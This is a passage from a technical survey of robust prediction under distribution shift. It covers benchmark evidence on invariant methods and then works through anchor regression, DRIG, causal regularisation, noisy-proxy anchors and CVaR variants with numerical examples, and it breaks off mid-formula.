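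The largest such subset, relative to its dataset, came from chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues took models trained on four X-ray collections to detect whether an image showed a medical finding, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

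The correlation was close to zero for the images that models most often misclassified, so these subsets are not just the hardest images. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. But the search picked images because the better models did worse on them, and the check on other models does not show that a developer could have identified the affected patients beforehand. In the chest data, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the subset and 61% overall, a difference too small to identify individual cases. The researchers also did not test whether an invariant model would have done better on these images.

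The evidence is less clear for large pretrained models. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks, and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 even on the selected subsets. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have seen all of these public datasets during pretraining or none of them, and in either case the split between training and new environments is not meaningful.

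*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same concern about CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. CLIP is highly accurate on the standard benchmarks without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends using several test environments and replacing the usual supervised pretraining with self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch. Without these precautions, a large model may score well because it was pretrained on data like the test data.

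### Unneeded invariance and failed methods

Ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two possible explanations. The invariant methods may fail to find the stable relations, or they may find them and gain nothing. Only the second explanation would justify giving up invariance as a goal.

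Many of the negative results reflect a failure to find the stable relations. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it selected features in only one of them. The results on the other five don't show how well an invariant predictor would have done. IRM's weak results on PACS are equally inconclusive, since IRM aims for invariance but may not achieve it.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) separates the two explanations more clearly by adding a spurious correlation to clinical data and reversing it in the test environment. Domain-generalisation methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, in which case ordinary training did worse than chance. They still performed far worse than an ordinary model trained on the original data, which lacked the added correlation. Ignoring the correlation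 would have been very valuable, but the methods did not manage to do it. The same difficulty can arise with large language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), seven standard remedies failed to close an 8.4-point gap for classifiers of malicious prompts.

A study can show that invariance is unnecessary only if it includes a predictor known to be stable or searches widely enough to have found one. Nastl and Hardt come closest, testing 500 random feature subsets per task. Only a few subsets were significantly more accurate in the new environment than the full set, all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. The task on childhood lead exposure has only seven features, so 500 draws could cover nearly all of its 128 possible subsets, and it is fairly safe to conclude that dropping features would not have helped there. The sepsis task has 40 features and about a trillion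 subsets, so the same test is much weaker evidence there.

In the student task, every random subset of features that beat the full set lacked the feature recording which skill, such as rounding, a question tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so a developer who kept only causal features would have kept the feature most clearly worth dropping.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* provides some evidence that a method can learn stable relations without generally improving accuracy. Several algorithms favored invariant relations over spurious ones despite wrong labels in the training data. But experiments on synthetic and real datasets gave no clear evidence that this property improves performance in general, possibly because real data seldom meet the theory's conditions.

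Some results favour causal methods, although they come from the methods' own developers. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a method that was competitive in average accuracy and better than every baseline in its worst environment. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features without restricting the model to causes. On American census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the test data came from another state or a later year. In two of the three shifts, a competing method that builds features from correlations did worse than ordinary training on the original features, which is evidence against adding features indiscriminately.

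A small shift may also prevent a developer from using correct causal knowledge to improve predictions. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression when the developer knows which sets of features may be invariant and has a few labelled examples from the new environment. Large shifts create large differences in error between these sets, which makes the best one easier to identify. After a small shift, two sets may differ in error by less than roughly 1/n, where n is the number of labelled examples, and then no procedure can reliably match the better one.

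## The case for partial stability: anchor regression

When shifts in X are larger than in training but still limited, the best slope in the running example lies between those of OLS and the causal predictor. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al.) covers this middle range. It keeps every feature, and a single parameter, γ, sets how far the coefficients move from OLS towards values that withstand larger shifts.

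The method requires an anchor, a variable that marks where the training data differ and is not caused by any other variable in the model. A hospital identifier or a date can be an anchor. A patient's ward would be a poor one, because doctors choose it based on how ill the patient is. The model uses the anchor only during training, so it can make predictions for a hospital that was not in the training data.

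### Two parts of the residual

Suppose all variables have mean zero in training. For a vector of coefficients b, the residual R = Y − b·X is the difference between the target and the prediction. Let R_A be the best linear prediction of R from the anchor. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[(R − R_A)²] + γE[R_A²],

where the expectations are over the training distribution.

If the anchor is a hospital identifier, coded as a set of 0–1 indicators, R_A is the average residual in the patient's hospital. E[R_A²] is large when the model predicts too high in some hospitals and too low in others, while E[(R − R_A)²] measures the spread of the residuals within hospitals. R_A and R − R_A are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the mean squared error E[R²], and the objective equals E[R²] + (γ − 1)E[R_A²]. For γ above 1, this is least squares with a penalty on differences between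 the hospitals' average residuals.

For example, take two hospitals of equal size. One model has average residuals of +2 and −2 in them and a residual variance of 9 within each, so its mean squared error is 9 + 4 = 13. Another has average residuals of +1 and −1 and a variance of 13 within each, so its mean squared error is 13 + 1 = 14. The first model is therefore better by the OLS criterion. With γ = 5, the anchor regression scores are 9 + 5 × 4 = 29 and 13 + 5 × 1 = 18, so the second model is better by that criterion because its average errors differ less between hospitals.

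### From OLS to instrumental variables

When γ is 0, only the spread within hospitals counts. Minimising it is equivalent to removing from X and Y everything that A linearly predicts, then regressing what remains of Y on what remains of X. Regressing Y on X and A together gives the same coefficients for X. When γ is 1, the objective is the total mean squared error and the solution is OLS.

As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal slope of 1 in the running example. In its standard two-stage form, the analyst regresses X on A, then regresses Y on the predicted values of X, which vary only with A. If A is a valid instrument, meaning that it is unrelated to the confounder H and affects Y only through X, then H cannot contribute to the association between the predicted values and Y, and the slope is the causal effect.

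With several features, the limit gives the causal coefficients only if there are at least as many independent anchors as features. Five hospitals provide four independent indicators, enough for at most four features. With more than four features, many coefficient vectors can make the average residual zero in every hospital, and the limit is the one with the smallest total error. With fewer than four, there may be no such vector, in which case the penalised loss grows without bound as γ increases, whatever the coefficients.

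### The running example for different values of γ

In training, the residual of a predictor with slope b is (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)U + V. The part that the anchor predicts is (1 − b)A, and A² is always 1, so the objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows how this slope performs when a shift t replaces A.

| γ | Slope | Error with no shift | Largest error for \|t\| ≤ √γ | More accurate than the causal predictor when \|t\| is below |
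|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 (OLS) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 4.65 | 4.82 | 6.48 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | – |

At γ = 5 the slope is 9/7 and the error is 197/49 + 4t²/49. Anchor regression is then more accurate than both OLS and the causal predictor when |t| is between about 1.48 and 3.46. OLS is the most accurate below that range, and the causal predictor is the most accurate above it. If no shift occurs, the error of anchor regression is 0.80 higher than that of OLS. At |t| = 5, its error is 6.06, compared with 14.33 for OLS and 5 for the causal predictor.

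If the modeller knows only that |t| will not exceed √5, or about 2.24, the slope with the smallest worst-case error is 9/7. That error is 4.43, compared with 5 for the causal predictor and 5.44 for OLS. The limit does not have to be exactly right, because for any γ, anchor regression has a lower error than the causal predictor until |t| reaches √(2γ + 2), well above the √γ for which it is optimal.

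### The worst-case theorem

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this relation between γ and the size of the shift holds in a large class of linear models. They assume that the training data satisfy

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + MA + ε,

where X, H and A may each contain several variables. The matrix B contains the effects of the features, the target and the confounders on one another, and M contains the effects of the anchors on them. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of A. The model may include feedback loops, as long as the equations have a unique solution. At deployment a vector v, the shift, replaces MA, and everything else stays the same. In the running example MA is (A, 0, 0) and v is (t, 0, 0).

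The robustness set C_γ contains every shift v for which

(w·v)² ≤ γE[(w·MA)²] for all vectors w.

In other words, the squared shift in any direction can be at most γ times the mean squared effect of the anchors in that direction during training. The theorem is that, for every b,

E[(R − R_A)²] + γE[R_A²] = max over v in C_γ of E_v[R²],

where E_v is the expectation after the shift v. The proof has four steps:

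1. Solving the model's equations makes X, Y and H linear functions of ε and the shift. The residual is therefore w·(ε + v), where w depends on b and B but not on v.
2. Since ε has mean zero and v does not depend on it, the error after a shift is E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
3. By the definition of C_γ, (w·v)² is at most γE[(w·MA)²], and some shift in the set reaches this limit. The worst-case error is therefore E[(w·ε)²] + γE[(w·MA)²].
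4. In training, the residual is w·ε + w·MA. Since ε is independent of A, the part that A predicts is w·MA and the rest is w·ε. The worst-case error from step 3 is therefore the anchor objective.

The equality holds for every b, so the coefficients that minimise the penalised loss also minimise the worst-case error. The penalised loss depends only on A, X and Y in the training data, so a modeller can minimise the worst-case error over a set of unseen distributions without knowing B, M or the number of hidden confounders. This is the main argument for anchor regression over methods that need the causal structure, but it holds only if the linear model is right and the deployment shift lies in C_γ.

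### The shifts in the robustness set

The set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the shifts the anchors produced in training. Since γ limits the square of the shift, the ellipsoid's width is proportional to √γ, so doubling the size of the shifts covered requires quadrupling γ.

One of the examples in *Anchor regression* has two features, a hidden confounder and two independent anchors with variance 1. One anchor raises the feature X₁ by 1 and H by 2, and the other raises only X₁ by 1. If x is the shift in X₁ and h the shift in H, the robustness set is

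(x − h/2)² + h²/4 ≤ γ.

This is a tilted ellipse. It includes shifts in H of up to 2√γ if X₁ moves with H, but only up to about 1.41√γ if X₁ stays fixed. It contains no shift that acts directly on the other feature, X₂, because neither anchor affected X₂ in training. If the data contain only the anchor that moves both X₁ and H, the ellipse collapses to a line segment on which h = 2x. Increasing γ then lengthens the segment but never adds a shift in X₁ alone.

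Adding anchors widens the set of shifts that anchor regression protects against, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that including anchors for shifts that will not occur makes predictions too conservative. Bühlmann describes the set as an amplification of the heterogeneity in the training data. Many other robust methods instead protect against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, so their users must specify what counts as near.

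In the running example, suppose the mean of H shifts by s, a direction absent from training, and A behaves as before. The error of anchor regression at γ = 5 is then about 4.10 + 2.94s², while that of OLS is 3.67 + 1.78s². Anchor regression does worse for every s because the anchor moved only X in training.

The theorem also requires the coefficients in B to stay fixed. A random v can represent extra noise in a feature, and the bound then applies to the mean square of v. But the theorem doesn't cover changes in the strength of an effect. In the earlier example, where Y causes Z with coefficient c, it gives no guarantee if c falls from 3 to 0 or becomes negative. It also gives no guarantee for the pneumonia model, where the danger came from a change in how asthma affected treatment.

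### Fitting by least squares

Anchor regression needs no special software. With Π_A denoting the projection that replaces a column of data by its best linear prediction from the anchors, the analyst computes

X̃ = X + (√γ − 1)Π_A X and Ỹ = Y + (√γ − 1)Π_A Y,

and regresses Ỹ on X̃ by ordinary least squares.

With hospitals as anchors, this transformation multiplies each hospital mean's distance from the overall mean by √γ and leaves the differences between patients in the same hospital unchanged. Suppose the mean blood pressure is 120 overall and 130 in one hospital, and a patient there has a reading of 137. The reading is 17 above the overall mean, of which 10 is due to the hospital and 7 to the patient. With γ = 4, the transformed value is 2 × 10 + 7 = 27 above the overall mean. The analyst then fits OLS to data in which the hospital means differ twice as much.

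The anchor regression formula coincides with the k-class estimators, which economists developed in the 1950s to improve on instrumental-variable estimates. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed this out to Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The usual p-values and confidence intervals from the transformed regression are not valid, because the hidden confounder affects the errors.

When there are more features than observations, the analyst can add a lasso penalty. For discrete anchors with equal weight, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound how far the fitted model's worst-case error exceeds the best possible. The bound shrinks in proportion to the number of observations in the smallest environment, so a study with 100,000 patients in one hospital and 50 in another has a much weaker guarantee than its total size suggests. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise equal weights when environments differ greatly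 in size, because a few large ones can otherwise dominate the penalty.

### Anchors that affect the target or the confounder

Instrumental-variable regression estimates a causal effect only if A has no direct effect on Y or H. This assumption is hard to defend when A is a hospital identifier, since hospitals treat patients differently and the people they serve differ in unmeasured ways. The worst-case theorem holds without this assumption, because M may contain effects of A on any of the variables.

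We can see the benefit of this by changing the running example so that the anchor acts on the confounder. Let H = A + W and X = H + U, where W, U and V are independent with variance 1, and keep Y = X + 2H + V. The residual is then (3 − b)(A + W) + (1 − b)U + V. Its anchor part vanishes at b = 3 instead of b = 1, and the anchor slope is (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). At deployment, s replaces A.

| Predictor | Slope | Error after a shift s in H |
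|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 5 + 4s² |
| OLS | 7/3 | 29/9 + 4s²/9 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 19/7 | 197/49 + 4s²/49 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | 3 | 5 |

The last three errors are the same as in the running example, with s in place of t. The causal predictor's error was constant when the shift acted on X, but here it is the largest for every nonzero s. Anchor regression has adapted to the different kind of shift because the training data contained small shifts of that kind.

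However, the limiting slope no longer has a causal interpretation. Since H = X − U, the equation for Y is equivalent to Y = 3X − 2U + V. The same data could therefore come from a system in which U is the hidden confounder, A is a valid instrument, and the causal effect of X on Y is 3, the limiting slope. In the original system the causal effect is 1. No amount of data on A, X and Y can distinguish the two systems, so the analyst cannot predict the effect of changing X directly. But for shifts that act through A, the predictions and their worst-case error are the same in both systems.

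A direct effect of the anchor on the target can make non-causal features more valuable. Suppose hospitals differ in how severe a disease is, so that Y = A + V, and the disease causes a symptom X = Y + U. The only feature is an effect of the target, so the causal predictor ignores it and has an error of 1 + t². OLS has a slope of 2/3 and an error of 5/9 + t²/9. As γ increases, the anchor slope (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) approaches 1, and the error approaches 1 for every t. Anchor regression protects against the shift here by relying more on the symptom, which works only because the symptom reflects the change in Y. If A changed Y but no feature changed with it, the anchor part of the residual would be the same for every b, and no value of γ would help.

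Bühlmann calls features "diluted causal" if they keep a nonzero coefficient as γ grows without limit. He argues that they are often more meaningful than the features with large OLS coefficients, because they help explain Y in a stable way under many strong shifts. The symptom would count as diluted causal even though treating it would not cure the disease, so the label describes stability under a class of shifts and should not guide interventions. Invariant causal prediction is more conservative when environments affect Y directly. Given enough data, it typically rejects every subset of features and so identifies no causes, but it also gives the developer no predictor.

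Bühlmann also simulated a case in which the anchors affect Y directly. He trained on 300 observations with ten features and two anchors, and multiplied the anchors by √10 in the test data, so that the mean squared shift was ten times as large as in training. With γ fixed in advance at 7, anchor regression predicted substantially better than OLS. When the test data had no new shift, it did slightly worse. (He extends the objective to nonlinear models with a procedure called anchor boosting.)

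The trade-off disappears if the solutions for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ are equal, because every γ then gives the same coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, when some coefficients can remove the anchor part of the residual entirely, this predictor has the same error under every shift in the anchor directions, and OLS on the shifted data would give the same coefficients. Under further conditions, including that some anchor acts on each feature and that there are no feedback loops, the coefficients are causal and no hidden confounder affects both features and target. In the running example, the two solutions are 2 and 1, and the confounder causes the gap. An analyst can compare the two solutions before choosing γ, since the choice matters little for these shifts if they are close.

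### A test on bicycle rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on the bicycle-rental data that Subbaswamy and colleagues also used. They kept the same target and four weather features, after removing the effects of weekdays and holidays. They used the date as the anchor, with one level per day, because rentals vary a lot from day to day for reasons other than the weather. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over the five splits.

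They calculated the mean squared error for each test day and compared quantiles of this error across days. Increasing γ reduced the error on the worst days and slightly increased it on the best days, as the theory predicts. The 90th percentile (the error exceeded on one day in ten) was lowest at a γ of about 2, where it was 10% lower than with OLS. The 5th percentile was lowest at a γ of about 0.35.

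The 10% is probably optimistic, because it comes from the γ that did best on the test blocks. In practice a developer would have to choose γ beforehand, and the researchers recommend cross-validation for this. A γ of 2 is close to OLS. In the running example it would give a slope of 1.5, much nearer to the OLS slope of 1.67 than to the instrumental-variable slope of 1. The experiment therefore supports a little protection against shifts, but gives no reason to go as far as the instrumental-variable solution. It also compares anchor regression only with other values of γ. In the stock-return test by Gu and colleagues, anchor regression did poorly against a different method.

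### Classes and censored outcomes

Squared error suits numerical outcomes that are observed exactly, but many medical outcomes are binary, such as death or survival, or graded, such as disease severity. Others are censored, meaning that the study ended before the event of interest happened, so the researcher knows only that it had not occurred by a certain time. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends anchor regression to such outcomes, provided that their possible values have an order. This includes any outcome with two classes but excludes a choice among several unordered classes.

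Their models predict the whole distribution of the outcome. The probability that Y is at most y is F(h(y) − β·X), where F is a fixed curve, such as the logistic function, and h is an increasing function that the analyst estimates from the data. With a logistic F and two classes, this is logistic regression. The loss to minimise is

average negative log-likelihood + ξ × mean square of the part of the score residual that the anchors predict.

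The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed outcomes are under the model. The score residual generalises the ordinary residual. It is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes when a small constant is added to the model's linear score for an observation.

- For linear regression with normal errors, the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by its standard deviation. The method is then equivalent to anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2.
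- For logistic regression with two classes, it is the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability.
- For a censored time in a logistic model, it is the probability the model gave to the event happening before observation stopped.

When the outcome is death and the anchors are hospitals, the penalty applies to differences between each hospital's predicted and observed death rates. If a model predicts that 8% of a hospital's patients will die and 12% do, the average score residual there is 0.04. A larger ξ penalizes such differences more heavily.

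The guarantees are weaker than for linear anchor regression. Kook and colleagues do not prove that their loss equals a worst-case risk. They show that if the mean score residual is a linear function of the anchors, as it always is for discrete anchors, it becomes the same under every intervention on the anchors as ξ grows without limit. The rest of the residual distribution may still change. The limit does not recover the causal coefficient, even if the anchors are valid instruments, and the estimates were biased in simulations.

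They tested the method on house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with the town as the anchor. They fitted each model on 91 towns and predicted prices in the one left out, repeating this for every town. Prices above $50,000 are censored and recorded as $50,000. Three districts, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, were always the hardest to predict. Predictions for them improved as ξ increased, up to a point, while those for most other towns got worse. In the linear model, a ξ of 1 or 10 (a γ of 3 or 21) noticeably reduced the worst loss and only slightly increased losses elsewhere.

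Accounting for the censored prices also improved predictions for these three districts, and slightly reduced the additional benefit of the penalty. So some of the difficulty in predicting prices there came from treating capped prices as exact. A developer who sees large errors in one environment should check for such a mistake before giving up accuracy elsewhere for robustness. With very large ξ, all the coefficients shrank towards zero. Kook and colleagues attribute this to towns being weak instruments, meaning that towns explain little of the variation in the features.

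Simulations with outcomes in ordered classes matched the pattern expected from the linear theory. The anchor was +1 or −1 in training, and the researchers fixed it at 1, 1.8 or 3 at deployment. Stronger penalties improved predictions at 1.8 and 3 when the anchor had a weak effect on the feature. They made predictions worse when the anchor had a strong effect and stayed at 1, because the training data already contained shifts of that size.

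These simulations used four, six or ten classes. Kook and colleagues warn that a very large shift can push nearly all outcomes into the lowest or highest class, and that this problem is worst with only two classes. The linear theory is therefore a less reliable guide when shifts are extreme and the outcome has two classes, such as death in hospital.

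## Estimators for other kinds of bounded shift

The anchor regression theorem covers larger versions of the shifts in averages that a recorded anchor produced in training. The method gives no more protection than OLS if environments have the same averages but different spreads, and it gives less protection if the anchor was recorded with errors. It can also give up accuracy needlessly when a rare environment differs far more than the rest. Several researchers have changed the penalty to suit these cases, and each change alters which shifts the method covers.

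### Changes in variance

Suppose instead that, in the running example, X = H + U in one batch and X = D + H + U in the other, where D is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 2. The equation for Y is still Y = X + 2H + V. The residual then has mean zero in both batches, whatever the slope, so the anchor penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the OLS slope of 5/3 for every γ.

The data still contain useful information, because the error of a predictor with slope b is higher by 2(1 − b)² in the disturbed batch. Only the causal slope of 1 removes this difference. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) that uses such differences. It minimises

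R₀(b) + γ Σ w_e [R_e(b) − R₀(b)],

where R_e(b) is the mean squared error in environment e, R₀(b) is the error in the environment where it is smallest, and the weights w_e add up to 1.

With equal weights, the objective for the two batches is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)². This is the same formula that anchor regression gave for the original batches, so the slopes are the same. At γ = 5 the slope is 9/7, and the error after a shift of 5 is 6.06, compared with 14.33 for anchor regression on the new batches.

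DRIG is OLS on the least disturbed environment when γ = 0 and OLS on the pooled data when γ = 1. With two environments, it approaches causal Dantzig as γ goes to infinity. This limit gives the causal coefficients if the disturbances affect every feature and don't affect the target or the hidden confounders.

DRIG reduces to anchor regression when environments differ only in their means. Suppose the noise has the same distribution everywhere, apart from a fixed shift that depends on the environment, and one reference environment has no shift. The residual variance is then the same in every environment, so it cancels from R_e(b) − R₀(b) and leaves the squared average residual in environment e. The weighted sum of these squares is the anchor penalty.

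The robustness set uses the matrix S_e, which contains the mean squares and mean products of the noise terms in environment e, including the effects of hidden confounders. If v is the noise at deployment, DRIG minimises the worst-case error over all v for which

E[vvᵀ] ≤ S₀ + γ Σ w_e (S_e − S₀).

The inequality means that the matrix on the right limits the mean square of v in every direction. In anchor regression, γ multiplies only the part of this matrix that comes from the means. With two environments, raising γ therefore extends protection in at most two directions, however many variables changed. DRIG extends protection in every direction if all the variables were disturbed.

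One example from Shen and colleagues has a single feature, with Y = 2X + noise. In the reference environment, X and the noise in Y each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5, as a hidden confounder might produce. The second training environment adds a disturbance to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The table shows the errors for deployment disturbances of three sizes. It includes GroupDRO, which minimises the largest error across the training environments.

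| Predictor | Slope | No disturbance | Mean square 5 | Mean square 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS, reference environment | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 3.88 |
| OLS, pooled data | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| GroupDRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Causal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression uses only the 0.5 change in the mean, so at the same γ it stays closer to OLS than DRIG does. GroupDRO has no parameter for shifts larger than those in training. DRIG at γ = 5 covers disturbances with a mean square of up to 3.125, but stays more accurate than the causal predictor up to 7.25.

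In a second example, the disturbance also affects Y. The causal predictor's error then rises with the size of the disturbance. DRIG at γ = 5 has a lower error at every size if the disturbance has the same form as in training.

DRIG's main limit is that it needs a reference environment whose noise is the smallest in every direction, although Shen and colleagues show that a group of weakly disturbed environments can also serve as the reference. For example, the original batches, with A = +1 and A = −1, have the same mean squared error for every slope, so the penalty vanishes and DRIG returns OLS. An analyst could avoid this by measuring X and Y as differences from their averages in one batch, which would then count as undisturbed.

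### Estimating worst-case error from two environments

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, had already proposed a closely related objective for two environments, one undisturbed and one with a disturbance to the features. They minimise half the sum of the two errors plus λ/2 times the difference between the errors. Increasing λ raises the error on the training data but makes the error vary less between environments. This is the DRIG objective with equal weights and γ = 1 + λ.

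They also give a simple formula for worst-case error. Let R₀ be a predictor's error in the undisturbed environment and R₁ its error in the disturbed one. If the mean square of a future disturbance is at most 1 + τ times that of the training disturbance in every direction, the largest possible error is

R₁ + τ(R₁ − R₀).

In the two batches above, OLS has errors of 3.22 and 4.11. For disturbances with up to three times the mean square of D, τ is 2 and its worst-case error is 4.11 + 2 × 0.89 = 5.89. For the slope of 9/7, the errors are 4.02 and 4.18, and the worst-case error is 4.51. An analyst can calculate these worst-case errors from the errors in the two environments, without measuring D or H.

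With limited data, the analyst can only estimate R₀ and R₁. Kania and Wit prove that, with high probability, the true worst-case error of a given predictor is at most its estimated value plus a margin. The margin grows in proportion to the size of the shifts covered, and also grows with the size of the coefficients and the variances of the data. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The environment with fewer observations affects the margin most. The margin grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so adding features has little effect. The proof assumes normally distributed data, although Kania and Wit say weaker conditions suffice.

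The margin can be very wide. Suppose there are ten features, every variable has variance 1, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1. For shifts with up to twice the mean square seen in training, the margin that holds with probability at least 90% is about 1.64 with 1,000 observations per environment, which is larger than the variance of the target. With 100,000 observations per environment, it falls to about 0.14. The bound explains what makes an estimate of worst-case error unreliable, but it is not a realistic forecast of error for a developer with a small study.

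Kania and Wit tested their method on yeast genes. They had 262 measurements of unmodified yeast and 1,479 measurements each taken after deleting one gene. They predicted the activity of one gene from ten others and split the deletion data into 25 parts, testing on one part at a time. Their method had a lower error than causal Dantzig in all 25 tests. It also better predicted the quantity of fish sold at a market from the price. In that experiment, they trained on stormy and fair days separately and tested on Wednesdays, which they had excluded from the training data.

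These tests show that using the fully invariant solution can increase prediction error when data are limited, because its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. The reported comparison is only with causal Dantzig, so it does not show how much a positive λ improves on OLS. The guarantee also excludes direct shifts in the target, and the worst-case formula no longer holds if a disturbance raises Y other than through X.

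### Anchors measured with error

Sometimes the analyst knows what makes environments differ but cannot measure it exactly. For example, socioeconomic status may affect both a patient's current health and later outcomes, but the medical records contain only a rough indicator of it, called a proxy. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* extends anchor regression to such proxies.

Return to the original running example, where A is +1 or −1, and suppose that the analyst sees only W = A + noise, with noise of variance 1. Let R be the residual. The mean square of the part of R that W predicts is

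E[RW]²/E[W²] = (1 − b)²/2,

because the noise doubles E[W²] but does not change E[RW]. With the true anchor, it would be (1 − b)². The penalty is therefore only half as large as it should be, and γ = 5 has the same effect as γ = 3 with the true anchor. The slope is 1.40 instead of 1.29, and the robustness set includes shifts of up to √3, or 1.73, instead of √5, or 2.24.

More generally, let ρ be the share of the variance of W that comes from A, known as the reliability ratio. With a single anchor and γ above 1, the proxy gives the protection of a true anchor with the smaller penalty

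1 + (γ − 1)ρ.

As the proxy gets noisier, the solution approaches OLS. An analyst who knew that ρ was ½ could choose γ = 9 to obtain the protection intended at γ = 5. But the analyst generally cannot determine ρ from data on X, Y and W alone. The researchers give an example in which every value of ρ from 0.06 to 1 fits the same observed distribution. For a nominal γ of 5, the effective value could then be anywhere from 1.24 to 5.

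With several anchors, noise can also change the shape of the robustness set. If W measures income accurately and smoking poorly, the set shrinks more in the direction of smoking. Raising γ until the set covers the intended shifts in smoking then protects against larger shifts in income than intended, which reduces accuracy when shifts are small.

This problem is specific to bounded shifts. If W responds to every direction in which A varies, then W predicts none of the residual exactly when A predicts none of it. With unlimited data, someone seeking full invariance could therefore use the noisy proxy as if it were the true anchor, but protection against shifts up to a stated size requires knowing how noisy the proxy is or having a second proxy.

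If there is a second proxy, Z = A + independent noise, the analyst can replace the penalty with

E[RW]E[RZ]/E[WZ].

In the running example, E[RW] and E[RZ] are both 1 − b, and E[WZ] is 1 because the two noises are independent. The penalty is then (1 − b)², the same as with the true anchor. The researchers prove that this restores the original robustness set in the general linear model without estimating ρ.

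This result requires each proxy to respond to every direction of variation in the anchor. A measure of income and a measure of smoking do not count as two proxies for a patient's circumstances, because neither can be used to estimate the noise in the other. The noise in the two proxies must also be independent. If both proxies come from the same faulty form and their errors have a covariance of 0.5, E[WZ] rises to 1.5 and the penalty is again too small.

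### A known direction of shift

The same paper also covers the case where an analyst can predict how the anchor will change. Its targeted version of anchor regression minimises the expected error when the anchor has a specified mean and covariance at deployment. The same estimator minimises the worst-case error over an ellipsoid of shifts around that mean, and the ellipsoid's shape can differ from that of the variation seen in training.

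In the running example, someone who knows that the shift will be exactly 5 can predict Y as 2X − 5. Subtracting 5 corrects the mean, and the slope of 2 makes the best use of the information about H, so the error is 3, compared with 5 for the causal predictor and 14.33 for OLS. However, if no shift occurs, the error is 28. Specifying a variance around the expected shift reduces this risk by moving the slope towards 1.

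The researchers tested both ideas on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities. They predicted the concentration of fine particles from weather data, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of city and test season. They used temperature as the proxy and withheld it from the ordinary and anchor models at prediction time. They chose γ from the range 1 to 41 by holding out one training season at a time, using the first year of data. This gave γ = 1, which is OLS, in 11 cases and γ = 41 in the other nine, which are the cases the table covers.

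| Method | Average squared error | Cases better than OLS | Largest increase over OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.537 | – | – |
| Anchor regression, temperature | 0.531 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Anchor regression, two noisy copies of temperature | 0.531 | 6 | 0.007 |
| Targeted anchor regression, temperature | 0.525 | 8 | 0.001 |
| OLS with temperature, corrected for its new average | 0.569 | 4 | 0.150 |

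Anchor regression reduced the average error by about 1%, and the targeted version by about 2%. The targeted version used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season, which a developer might have only as a forecast. The last method in the table used the new mean but not the variance, and did worse than OLS.

Using two noisy copies of temperature instead of one left the average error of anchor regression at 0.531 and reduced that of the targeted version from 0.529 to 0.526. This was a weak test of the second proxy, because the researchers made the proxies by adding noise to temperature, which still accounted for 90% of their variance. At γ = 41, a single proxy of this kind has an effective γ of 37, so the noise had removed little protection for a second proxy to restore.

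### Rare shifts

Ordinary anchor regression penalises the average of the squared mean residuals across environments, so a large error in a few environments can have little effect on the penalty. Londschien replaces this average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of environments, weighted by their size.

For example, if four hospitals of equal size have squared mean residuals of 16, 4, 1 and 1, the overall average is 5.5. CVaR is 10 for α = 0.5, because it averages the two worst hospitals, and 16 for α = 0.25. If the worst α fraction of the data includes only part of a hospital, only that part counts toward the average. At α = 1, CVaR is the overall average.

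CVaR anchor regression minimises

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²),

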